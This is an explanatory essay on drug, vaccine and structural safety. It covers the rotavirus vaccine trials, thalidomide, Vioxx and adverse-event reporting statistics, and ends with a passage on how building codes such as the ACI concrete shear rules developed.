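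*Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004) describes the larger studies that followed. Researchers in 19 states compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 similar infants who had not, and estimated that the vaccine made the condition 37 times as likely between three and seven days after the first dose. A study of 463,277 children in managed-care organisations gave an estimate of 30 times. Because the condition is rare, these increases amounted to only one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants. Wyeth withdrew RotaShield in October 1999, a little over a year after its approval.

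### Testing the next vaccines on 60,000 infants

Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and now had to show that it did not cause the same harm. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, by Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), most of them Merck employees, describes how the company designed its trial. The trial ran for four years at more than 500 sites in 11 countries and enrolled about 70,000 infants. At the time, most new vaccines were tested on 5,000 to 10,000 people before approval.

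Even with 60,000 infants, Merck's statisticians expected only about eight cases of intussusception in the weeks after vaccination if the vaccine was harmless. Staff contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and an independent board learned of each confirmed case and whether the infant had received vaccine or placebo. The board compared the two groups over the full 42 days after a dose. Because most RotaShield cases had occurred in the first week, it also made a comparison that concentrated on that week. Under the first-week rule, three cases among vaccinated infants, with none on placebo in any of the 42-day periods, would have been enough for the board to recommend stopping the trial.

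Heyse and colleagues simulated the trial thousands of times. A harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of being stopped, while a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk had an 85% to 91% chance.

The board never had to stop the trial. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases among 34,035 vaccinated infants within 42 days of a dose and five among 34,003 on placebo. After adjustment for the repeated checks, the estimated relative risk was 1.6 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 6.4). GlaxoSmithKline tested its vaccine, Rotarix, on 63,225 infants and found six cases in the vaccine group and seven on placebo within 31 days of a dose. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.9 fewer cases per 10,000 infants to 2.2 more, so the trial could not rule out RotaShield's average excess of about one in 10,000. The argument that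 these vaccines were safer than RotaShield therefore depended partly on knowing when infants given RotaShield had fallen ill.

Both vaccines turned out to carry a smaller risk that the trials could not have detected. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (Yih et al., 2014) estimates 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants, with an interval from 0.2 to 3.2, based on 507,874 first doses of RotaTeq. For Rotarix, Contemporary Pediatrics gives an estimate of 5.3 per 100,000. At those rates, the expected excess was half a case in the whole RotaTeq trial and fewer than two cases in the Rotarix trial. Detecting RotaTeq's excess with 80% power would have required about 2.5 million infants in each group, even if researchers looked only at the three weeks after the first dose, and the two groups together would outnumber all the babies born in the United States in a year.

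American health authorities accepted this risk. *Benefits of Rotavirus Vaccine and Intussception*, a gutsandgrowth blog post summarising the 2014 studies, puts it at 45 to 213 cases of intussception a year nationwide, against about 53,000 hospital admissions prevented. In January 2026 the US health department stopped recommending the vaccine for every infant and left the decision to parents and doctors (Owermohle, 2026, *US overhauls childhood vaccine schedule to recommend fewer shots*). The change was part of a wider effort to bring the American schedule closer to those of other countries. In November a judge was delaying the cuts (Shalev, 2026, *Kennedy Cut Six Vaccines; Six Diseases May Follow Measles*).

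### What waiting costs

The case for large trials before release is strongest for vaccines like these, because doctors give them to healthy babies, most of whom would never have become seriously ill with rotavirus. Heyse and colleagues argue that a trial designed like theirs would probably have stopped RotaShield before it reached the public. The FDA's outside advisers unanimously approved Merck's safety criteria in 2000. Regulators still asked for studies after approval, because infants in everyday practice may differ from those in a trial.

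Large trials take time, though, and people who would have benefited go without the product in the meantime. The Sentinel Initiative's *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination In U.S. Infants* dates RotaTeq's American licence to February 2006, more than six years after Wyeth withdrew RotaShield. Rotavirus killed hundreds of thousands of children a year during that time. The delay can't be blamed for all of those deaths, since poor countries often wait years for new vaccines anyway.

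The balance of risks also depended on where a child lived. In the United States, RotaShield would have caused about 400 bowel obstructions a year if every infant had received it, and the disease it prevented killed at most 40 children a year. Worldwide, about 130 million children were born each year and 600,000 died of rotavirus, or 46 in every 10,000. If RotaShield had prevented only a third of those deaths, it would have saved about 15 children for every one in whom it caused an obstruction. Obstructions were more likely to be fatal where surgeons were scarce, but even if every one had been, the vaccine would have saved far more children than it killed. The bioethicist Charles Weijer argued in 2000 that its benefits might outweigh its risks for children in developing countries. But no other country introduced RotaShield, and any government that did would have had to defend giving its children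 a vaccine that Americans had rejected.

Some regulators accept less evidence before approval and collect more afterwards. Under ICH E1, Japan accepts as few as 500 patients because it requires surveillance once the drug is on sale. India licensed its own rotavirus vaccine, ROTAVAC, in January 2014, when rotavirus was killing roughly 43,000 Indian children a year. The trials before licensing were too small to assess the risk of intussusception, according to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*, so researchers checked for it in three states during the rollout. They found no increase within 21 days of any dose. If ROTAVAC had been as risky as RotaShield, they would have learned it from children already vaccinated.

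## How does adverse-event reporting find harms after approval?

Doctors exposed RotaShield's danger by sending reports to a national system. Governments built such systems because of the thalidomide disaster. In 1957 the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as an over-the-counter sedative. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea and poor sleep. Some of these women had babies with very short or missing arms and legs, a condition called phocomelia that most doctors had never seen.

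No authority was collecting cases, so each hospital knew only about its own. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician who had been questioning the mothers, told Grünenthal that he suspected thalidomide, and the company withdrew it in West Germany within two weeks. A month later the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to the *Lancet* that about 1.5% of babies normally have congenital abnormalities, but he was seeing severe ones in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug. By then it had been on sale for four years and had harmed more than 10,000 children. Nobody could explain how it caused the harm, and researchers did not identify cereblon, the protein thalidomide binds to in the embryo, until 2010.

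Thalidomide harmed few American children because Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who handled the application, kept asking for better safety data. One of her reasons was a letter in a British medical journal from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage while taking the drug.

### From one doctor's suspicion to a new label

Governments wanted doctors to have somewhere to report such suspicions before a disaster grew. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark set up the first national schemes in the 1960s, according to *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*. British doctors have reported since 1964 on reply-paid yellow cards, which gave the Yellow Card scheme its name. In 1968 the World Health Organization started an international programme in which countries pool their reports, because the combined reports may reveal patterns too faint to notice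 in one country. More than 150 countries now take part. Pharmacovigilance is the term for collecting and analysing this information.

Suppose an American doctor admits a woman with liver failure three weeks after she started taking a hypothetical drug, D. The doctor can report the case without proving that the drug caused it. She fills in a form with the patient's age and sex, the drug and dose, the dates, the outcome and any other medicines, and sends it to FDA or the manufacturer. She may also choose not to report it, since American law doesn't require doctors to report most drug reactions. Manufacturers, however, must tell FDA within 15 days of learning of a serious reaction that the label doesn't mention.

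Once the report reaches the database, staff give the event a code from a standard medical dictionary, so that "liver failure" and "hepatic failure" count as the same event. FDA scientists regularly search the database for a signal, a pattern in reports that suggests a possible causal link and calls for investigation. They then read the individual cases. A case is stronger evidence that the drug caused the harm if the liver recovered when the patient stopped taking it, and weaker evidence if the patient also had hepatitis or drank heavily.

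FDA publishes a list of new signals every quarter. *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* states that a drug's appearance on the list does not mean FDA has concluded that the drug causes the harm. FDA's scientists may decide that no action is necessary. Otherwise the agency may require a label change, ask for more data, or require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a programme for controlling a known danger. It can also have a drug suspended or withdrawn.

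Thalidomide is now sold in the United States under such a programme. FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, and women who could become pregnant must have regular pregnancy tests while taking it. Doctors knew which harm to prevent, and when it could occur, more than a decade before anyone found the protein involved.

### Comparing one drug's reports with all the others

FDA cannot read every report closely. It says it has been receiving about 6 million a year on all the products it regulates. Analysts therefore use statistics to choose which drugs to look at first. They start by counting reports in a two-by-two table.

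| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug D | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 199,000 | 200,000 |

Liver failure makes up 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%, of the reports on drug D. It makes up 1,000 ÷ 200,000, or 0.5%, of the reports on all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second:

PRR = 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4

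If liver failure made up the same share of reports for drug D as for other drugs, the ratio would be 1 and the table would show five reports of liver failure for drug D instead of 20. *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset* lists this ratio as the measure used for the British Yellow Card data. The Dutch centre uses a similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, which divides the product of one diagonal pair of cells by the product of the other. Here it is (20 × 199,000) ÷ (980 × 1,000), or 4.06.

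By convention, analysts call a drug and an event a signal when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistic called chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if the two shares were equal, and chance alone pushes it above 4 slightly less than 5% of the time. For drug D, chi-squared is about 44.

The second and third tests guard against results based on too few reports. If drug D had only 50 reports and one named liver failure, the share would still be 2% and the ratio would still be 4. But the drug would fail both tests, because chi-squared would be about 2.3 and there would be fewer than three reports of liver failure. Some researchers also calculate a confidence interval for the ratio, as in *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*, and require its lower end to be above 1. With 20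 reports of liver failure out of 1,000, the interval runs from 2.6 to 6.2.

These tests can still produce many false alarms, because a database covering 2,000 drugs and 1,000 kinds of event has two million possible drug-event pairs. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics in the Japanese database, therefore adds a stricter significance test that accounts for the number of pairs.

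### Why a ratio of 4 does not mean four times the risk

The table shows only how many people sent in a report. To calculate a patient's risk of liver failure, an analyst would need to know how many people took drug D and how many of them developed liver failure.

Suppose people reported 6% of the liver failures on drug D. The 20 reports would represent about 333 cases. If 50,000 people had taken the drug, about one in 150 would have had liver failure, which would probably end its sale. If 5 million had taken it, the figure would be about one in 15,000, and some of those people would have had liver failure without the drug. The ratio is 4 whether 50,000 or 5 million people took the drug.

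The ratio can also change when the drug's danger stays the same. If patients sent in another 1,000 reports that drug D gave them a mild rash, liver failure would fall from 2% of the drug's reports to 1%, and the ratio would drop to 2. News coverage can raise the ratio, because doctors who have just read about liver damage from a drug are more likely to suspect and report it. A high ratio is a good reason to investigate, but a low ratio is weak evidence that the drug is safe.

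### How many harms nobody reports

The 6% in that example comes from Hazell and Shakir (2006), *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*. They gathered 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for drug reactions, for instance by following hospital patients, and checked how many of those reactions had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions were missing from that system, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. At the ends of that range, the 20 reports on drug D would represent about 110 or 1,000 cases.

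The evidence is mixed on whether doctors report serious reactions more reliably than others. In five studies of general practice, the median share of serious reactions missing from the official systems was 80%, compared with 95% for all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median was 95% even for serious reactions. In 19 studies that each followed a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, it was 85%.

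The gap also varies greatly from one harm to another. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared Yellow Cards with English hospital records for 20 types of reaction between 1996 and 2000. The number of Yellow Cards ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital episodes. A figure above 100% means that the hospital records were missing cases too. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a disease in which the skin dies and peels off in sheets. Only 4% of 674 cases over six years reached the national programme, although the disease is dramatic and drugs cause most cases. At one Australian hospital, by contrast, staff had filed reports for about 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Analysts therefore can't multiply the number of reports by a standard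 factor to get the true number of cases.

Bill Inman, who helped to set up the Yellow Card scheme, thought doctors under-reported adverse reactions because some believed that regulators allowed only safe drugs on the market, some were afraid of looking foolish or being sued, and others never got round to reporting. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, note that an earlier systematic review also found a strong link between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. If so, training might help, though a busy doctor gains little from filling in a form about a patient she has already treated.

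### How often regulators find something after approval

Even so, regulators learn a good deal about drugs after they go on sale. Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted 123 safety events affecting 71 of the products (32%): 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label) and 59 FDA safety announcements. For half of the 71 products, the first event came more than 4.2 years after approval.

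Problems were more common among products that FDA had approved with less evidence or under time pressure. The rate was about 2.2 times as high for products with accelerated approval, which FDA often grants on the basis of a surrogate endpoint, and 1.9 times as high for products it approved close to its legal deadline. The rate was 3.8 times as high for psychiatric drugs. These are associations, and they may partly reflect which drugs FDA and researchers watched most closely.

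FDA took at least one later safety action on 36 of the 52 cancer drugs to which it gave accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. That is a higher percentage than Downing and colleagues found, but it includes ordinary new warnings on labels, which they left out, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

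Neither study shows how much doctors' reports contributed, because the FDA also learns about harms from later trials and from studies of health records. A drug with no safety action may be safe, or nobody may have noticed the harm yet. In 2000, either could have been true of the painkiller Vioxx.

### Vioxx

Merck designed rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, to relieve pain with less risk of stomach ulcers than older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen. Those drugs block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, while blocking COX-1 weakens the stomach lining's protection. Vioxx blocked mainly COX-2, and the FDA approved it in May 1999.

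To show that the theory worked, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Researchers randomly assigned them to Vioxx, at twice the standard long-term dose, or to naproxen. Serious stomach and bowel complications were about half as common on Vioxx, as the theory predicted. But 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. If the two drugs had carried the same risk, a split this uneven would occur by chance in only about one in 650 trials. The researchers published the results in 2000, and *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* dates the first concern about the drug's effect on the heart to that study.

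The trial had no placebo group, so Vioxx might have caused heart attacks, or naproxen might have prevented them by making blood less likely to clot, as aspirin does. Merck preferred the second explanation, but to account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does in most trials. Merck's researchers had also not defined heart problems as an outcome in advance. FDA reviewers found many more major cardiovascular events in the raw data than the published paper reported.

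Theory also pointed to a danger. COX-2 helps blood vessels make prostacyclin, which discourages clotting, and COX-1 helps platelets make thromboxane, which encourages it. A drug that blocks only COX-2 could therefore tip the balance towards clots. Pharmacologists had raised this possibility before the VIGOR results came out, but nobody knew whether the effect was large enough to matter in patients.

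In 2001 a report in a leading American medical journal also found signs that Vioxx might increase the risk of heart disease, and Merck added a warning about the findings to the label in April 2002 at the FDA's request. KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns* reports that several later studies found more heart attacks and strokes among Vioxx patients, and that experts disagreed about how to interpret them. On 7 September 2004, Merck faxed Australian doctors a letter to reassure them that the drug was safe for the heart.

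Three weeks later, on 30 September, Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide. The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial Merck was running to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Researchers had randomly assigned 2,586 people to 25 mg of Vioxx a day or to a placebo for up to three years. Confirmed heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients per year on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo. Michigan Public (2004) reported the relative risk as 1.9. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could no longer explain the difference. FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004), published the same day, confirmed that the agency had not required the withdrawal.

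More than 80 million patients had taken Vioxx by then, according to the cardiologist Eric Topol in *Failing the Public Health* (2004). Topol, an early critic of the drug, argued that Merck and FDA could have prevented the disaster by heeding the warnings. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at FDA, later estimated with colleagues that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The range depends on applying trial risks to everyone who filled a prescription, but even the lower figure is far larger than the number of children thalidomide harmed.

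In testimony to the US Senate in November 2004, Graham argued that his own agency, the FDA, was unable to protect the country from another Vioxx, partly because the officials who had approved a drug also had the main say over what to do when it turned out to be dangerous. Sandra Kweder, a deputy director of the office that approved new drugs, defended the agency at the same hearing.

### Why reports caught RotaShield and missed Vioxx

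The FDA had been watching reports on Vioxx throughout. Steven Galson, who then ran its drug centre, said it was difficult to blame the drug for heart problems because so many Americans have heart attacks and strokes anyway, KFF Health News reported.

Adverse-event reporting found RotaShield's harm within a year but never established Vioxx's, even though Vioxx's was larger. RotaShield caused about 90 to 200 extra bowel obstructions per million infants vaccinated. At the rates in APPROVe, Vioxx would cause about 7,200 extra clotting events in a million similar patients in one year.

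A doctor reports a case only if she suspects the drug. In the days after vaccination when RotaShield made bowel obstruction about 37 times as common, it caused about 36 of every 37 cases among vaccinated infants. Among patients taking Vioxx, clotting events were only 1.9 times as common, so the drug caused fewer than half of them. Most of these patients were also old enough or ill enough that a doctor had another explanation.

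The proportional reporting ratio gives little help with commonly reported events, because it compares an event's share of the reports for one drug with its share for other drugs. If a rare condition appears in one of every 100,000 reports for other drugs, three cases among 1,000 reports for a new drug give a ratio of 300. But if heart attacks make up 2% of reports for other drugs, 20 cases among the new drug's 1,000 reports give a ratio of 1, and it would take 40 to reach the usual threshold of 2. Doctors would have to send in those 20 extra reports about events they thought were ordinary.

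Spontaneous reporting therefore works best for harms with a low background rate, meaning those that rarely occur in people who do not take the drug. It also works better when the harm looks unusual or soon follows a dose. The deformities caused by thalidomide were otherwise so rare that individual doctors noticed them, even though they appeared months after the mother took the drug. Modafinil's severe rashes are another example, since very few people develop such rashes without taking a drug.

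A randomized trial could have settled the question about Vioxx earlier. With event rates like those in APPROVe, the formula for comparing two rates gives a trial size of about 3,400 people per group, followed for one year. Merck had already enrolled more people than that in VIGOR, but VIGOR compared two active drugs and had no placebo group.

### Searching health records

Researchers can also find harms by looking at the records of everyone who took a drug, without waiting for a doctor to become suspicious. Graham led one such study of Vioxx before its withdrawal, using the records of 1.39 million members of Kaiser Permanente, an American health provider. Of these, 26,748 had taken Vioxx and 40,405 had taken a rival painkiller, Celebrex. High doses of Vioxx tripled the risk of heart attacks and sudden cardiac death, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for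 Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. The study also did not support Merck's argument about naproxen, because naproxen users had slightly more heart disease than people taking other painkillers of the same general kind. Senator Chuck Grassley accused FDA officials of silencing Graham when he concluded that doctors should not prescribe the high doses.

In 2007 Congress ordered FDA to build a permanent system for active surveillance, which means searching health records for harms instead of waiting for reports. The system had to cover at least 100 million people. FDA began a pilot in 2009 and launched the full version, the Sentinel System, in 2016. Insurers and health systems arrange their records of diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays in a common format but keep the data themselves. When FDA has a question, its analysts write a program, and each organisation runs it on its own records and sends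 FDA the summary results.

Unlike a database of reports, Sentinel provides both the number of people who took a drug and the number of them who had a given harm. Analysts can then compare new users of the drug with new users of another treatment for the same condition. They used Sentinel to estimate the small risk of bowel obstruction from the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq.

It can also clear a drug that reports have made look dangerous. After FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, doctors reported many cases of serious bleeding. They reported far fewer for the older drug warfarin, which also causes bleeding, because they had known about that danger for half a century and saw little point in reporting it. In 2012 FDA compared the two drugs in Sentinel's pilot data and found that new users of dabigatran were not bleeding more often than new users of warfarin.

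Because nobody assigns these patients to drugs at random, the comparisons are open to confounding, and insurance records often omit facts such as whether a patient smokes or takes over-the-counter aspirin. Confounding matters most for small increases in common harms. If Vioxx patients had been somewhat more likely to smoke, smoking could have explained part of a doubling in heart attacks, whereas no plausible difference between infants would explain a 37-fold increase in bowel obstructions. Sentinel also works best when somebody has already thought of a harm to look for, and a new drug may not have enough users for a clear answer for years.

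### Studies that companies owe

When neither reports nor health records can answer a question, someone has to run a new study. Before 2007, FDA had little power to make a company do this for a drug already on sale. The law that led to Sentinel let the agency require studies of serious risks. Pink Sheet's *Long-Term Commitments* (2008) describes the first letters in which FDA used this power. In each one, FDA explained why spontaneous reports and the surveillance system it had not yet built would not be enough. The required studies ranged from placebo-controlled trials to comparisons of past patients, with deadlines two to 12 years away.

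Companies were slow to finish the studies they had committed to when their drugs were approved. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, examined the 20 drugs that FDA approved in 2008. In efficacy trials, a median of 104 patients took each of the eight drugs that had expedited review, compared with 580 for each of the other 12. The 20 approvals came with 85 commitments to further study. By 2013 the companies had fulfilled 26 of these (31%) and submitted another eight for review. Five of the drugs had meanwhile acquired a new or expanded boxed warning, so patients were taking them before some questions about their safety had been answered.

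FDA's own figures for that period are slightly better. By September 2014, companies had fulfilled 57 of the 128 requirements set in fiscal year 2008, and FDA had released them from another 28, according to RAPS's *FDA Report Offers Complicated Picture of Industry*. That left about a third unresolved after six years. *New Drug Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments in the US* (2022), a review of 27 studies and dozens of government reports, concludes that delays were common and that companies never completed more than two-thirds of either their requirements or their commitments.

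More recent evidence looks better. Maximilian Siebert and colleagues looked at 370 drugs that FDA approved between 2016 and 2023 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Study*). The agency had attached 88 safety or efficacy trials to 59 of the drugs, and companies had completed 76 of the trials (86%). But the researchers counted only clinical trials, while the 85 commitments from 2008 included other kinds of study, so the improvement may be smaller than it appears. Companies were also less likely to publish safety trials (75%) than efficacy trials (94%). FDA reported in April 2026 that most manufacturers were meeting their obligations (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*). But a study can be on schedule and still be years from producing results if its deadline is far away.

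For about half of these study requirements that companies fulfilled in fiscal year 2014, FDA made them change the label or take other safety measures, according to the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

### A new American database in 2026

On 11 March 2026 FDA began replacing its seven reporting databases, which cost about $37 million a year to run, with one, the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). AEMS took over drug reports from FAERS, the previous drug database, and displays vaccine reports from VAERS, the system that exposed the harm from RotaShield. FDA planned to add reports on medical devices, food and tobacco by the end of May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, lists AI tools for digitising reports and removing personal details among AEMS's features.

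FDA now publishes reports as they arrive instead of quarterly. Outside researchers can therefore spot a pattern sooner, and a company will find it harder to hide one. The public can also read reports before anyone has checked whether the drug had anything to do with the event, and publicity about them may prompt more reports of the same kind.

Faster publication does not help when cases go unreported. In the same week, the FDA warned Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, for not reporting three deaths, one of them a suicide. Nobody has established that the drugs caused those deaths, but PharmTech (2026) points out that better infrastructure is of limited use if manufacturers' reports are late or incomplete.

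## How do building codes turn incomplete knowledge into design rules?

Like drug regulators, engineers learn from products that fail in use, but they mostly apply the lesson to the next design. Many rules in building codes began as such lessons.

### Rules written after boiler explosions

Nineteenth-century American factories ran on steam, and their boilers often blew up. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the decade after the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was founded in 1880, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. A typical engine ran at 30 pounds per square inch (psi) in 1850 and 80 psi in 1890, and many owners raised the pressure further to get more work from it.

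In March 1905 a boiler explosion levelled the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The factory was using an old boiler as a backup during maintenance on the newer one. No state had a legal boiler code at the time, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. Massachusetts wrote rules within a few years and other states followed with different ones, which made it harder to sell boilers across state lines. The federal government was reluctant to regulate industry, so ASME wrote a common code. The 1914 edition, published in 1915, was a single book of 114 small pages covering design, construction, inspection and testing.

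Engineers could calculate the stress in a boiler's wall, which is the steam pressure times the boiler's radius, divided by the wall's thickness. Take a boiler with a radius of 30 inches and half-inch plates that tear at 55,000 psi, joined by rivets that are 85% as strong as the plate. In theory it bursts at 55,000 × 0.5 × 0.85 ÷ 30, or about 780 psi. But nobody could calculate how many hidden flaws the plate had, how fast it would rust or how carelessly someone would run the boiler. The boiler code covered all these unknowns with a single safety factor of five, limiting new boilers to one-fifth of the theoretical bursting pressure, which here is 156 psi.

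### Who writes a code and who enforces it

Volunteers wrote the boiler code, including people who made boilers and people who used them. The American Concrete Institute (ACI) works similarly. Its Committee 318, which writes the American concrete standard, includes practising engineers, professors, builders, suppliers and public officials. Members vote on each proposed change and must respond to objections, and the public can comment on a draft before the institute publishes it. Recent editions of the standard came out in 2014, 2019 and 2025.

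The International Code Council, another private body, publishes a new edition of its model building code every three years. Anyone can propose a change, committees debate the proposals at public hearings, and government officials have the final vote. Some of the states and cities that adopt the code stay several editions behind. A laboratory finding therefore usually takes years to reach a building site. Committees can move faster after an unexpected failure, as they did when welded steel frames cracked in the Northridge earthquake of 1994.

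Once a city has adopted a code, its building department enforces it through permits. A licensed engineer designs the structure and signs the drawings, and the owner submits them with a permit application. Officials check the drawings against the code before construction can start. Inspectors then visit the site at set stages. They check the steel bars before workers pour the concrete, because the bars are hard to inspect afterwards. Technicians take samples from the concrete trucks and usually crush them after 28 days to measure their strength. The department lets people move in only after a final inspection. It can stop work that breaks the rules, and an engineer who signs an unsafe design can lose their licence.

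Officials check that the designer followed the rules and that the builder followed the drawings. Nobody loads the finished building until it breaks, so its safety depends heavily on whether the rules are right.

### Two warehouse roofs

Shear in concrete is a good example of how such a rule develops, because engineers have never agreed on a theory of it. The concrete itself resists the diagonal crack that would break a beam, and designers can add stirrups, vertical steel bars that hold the two sides of the crack together. Stirrups add expense and labour, so designers want to know how much shear the concrete can carry alone.

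In the early 1950s the US Air Force built warehouses to a common design at many of its bases. On 17 August 1955, about 4,000 square feet of the roof of one in Shelby, Ohio, suddenly fell. According to UNC Charlotte, which publishes case studies of structural failures, the roof was carrying only its own weight. Workers had noticed severe cracks two weeks earlier and propped up the girder. In September 1956 another warehouse roof collapsed near Macon, Georgia, although the Air Force had by then added a small amount of steel to the design.

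Both warehouses met the codes of the day. The designers of the Ohio girders had relied on the concrete alone to carry the shear where the roof broke. The girders were supposed to slide at joints as they shrank or changed temperature, but the joints had locked, so the concrete was also being stretched. When engineers at the Portland Cement Association bent and stretched test beams at the same time, the beams broke in the same way as the roofs. Warehouses with the same plans survived elsewhere because their joints worked.

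Anderson (1957), in *Rigid Frame Failures*, wrote that engineers did not fully understand how concrete members transfer shear. The Air Force stopped building such warehouses until it had a new design, and strengthened existing ones with steel straps. ACI also revised its shear rules, and in 1963 it adopted the formula that most American designers used until 2019:

V = 2 × √f × b × d

Here V is the shear force the concrete can carry, in pounds, f is the concrete's crushing strength in psi, b is the beam's width in inches, and d is the beam's effective depth, the distance in inches from the top of the beam to the steel bars near the bottom. For a beam 12 inches wide with an effective depth of 20 inches and concrete of 4,000 psi, V is 2 × 63.2 × 240, or about 30,400 pounds.

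The formula works only in these units, because the square root of a pressure is not a pressure. Engineers using metric units must replace the 2 with a different number. A committee fitted the formula to test results from broken beams, whereas a formula derived from mechanics would work in any units. The committee also drew the curve near the bottom of the scattered results instead of through the middle. *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test* (Xu, Dönmez and colleagues, 2023) puts the curve about 65% below the best average fit and calls the difference a "covert safety margin".

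### Deep beams turned out to be weaker

The formula implies that doubling a beam's depth doubles the shear the concrete can carry. But it was based on tests of beams with an average effective depth of only 13 inches, so the committee had little evidence about deep beams.

Four years after ACI adopted the formula, Kani (1967), in *How Safe are Our Large Reinforced Concrete Beams?*, reported tests on beams 6, 12, 24 and 48 inches deep. The deepest had a safety factor about 40% lower than that of otherwise similar small beams, and Kani saw no sign that the decline would stop at 48 inches.

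Other researchers confirmed the pattern but disagreed about the reason. Michael Collins and colleagues at the University of Toronto attribute it to crack width. The two rough faces of a crack grip each other and transmit some of the shear. In a slab twice as thick, the cracks near the middle are about twice as wide, so the faces grip less. Zdeněk Bažant of Northwestern University attributes it to the energy that a growing crack releases, which rises faster with size than the energy needed to extend the crack. Some evidence goes against the effect. *The effect of scale on the resistance of reinforced concrete beams*, a Purdue University thesis, compared ten beams, some 12 inches deep and others 30, and found no noticeable loss of strength when every dimension grew in proportion. From the formula ACI adopted in 2019, we would expect a drop of about a quarter.

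In Toronto, Collins's team tested a 53-ton strip of slab 13 feet deep, less than 10 inches wide and 62 feet long between its supports, with stirrups in only one end. *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020) reports that the end without stirrups failed under an applied load of 685 kilonewtons, about 154,000 pounds. The American rules of 2014 predicted 2,615 kilonewtons, almost four times as much. A companion strip one foot deep, made from the same concrete, withstood 2.8 times as much shear stress before breaking.

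Before the test, the team had invited engineers and academics to predict the failure load. Half of the 66 entries were between 1.5 and 5.5 times too high. The Canadian code, which already included an allowance for size, gave 675 kilonewtons, an error of about 1%.

One such match proves little. Xu and colleagues studied a similar test at Berkeley in 2021, for which the best of 59 predictions was within 2.7% of the measured load. Entrants had been told the concrete's required crushing strength but not other properties that affect cracking, and similar beams vary a lot in strength. Xu and colleagues therefore put the chance of coming that close at around 0.9%, and they call these competitions a lottery. The better evidence for the Canadian rule comes from 20 Toronto specimens, from about 4 inches to 12.6 feet in effective depth. On average they were 8% stronger than the rule predicted, and the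 ratio of measured to predicted strength varied by about 9% around that average. The same specimens were on average 18% weaker than the 2014 American rule predicted, and the ratio varied by 29%. But all of them came from one laboratory, and Collins helped to develop the theory behind the Canadian rule.

### The size factor of 2019

In 2019 ACI finally changed the formula. For beams and slabs without at least a minimum of stirrups, designers now multiply the concrete's strength by a size factor:

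√(2 ÷ (1 + d/10))

The factor is capped at 1, so it makes no difference up to an effective depth of 10 inches. It is 0.82 at 20 inches, 0.53 at 60 inches, and 0.35 for the Toronto slab, which has an effective depth of 151 inches.

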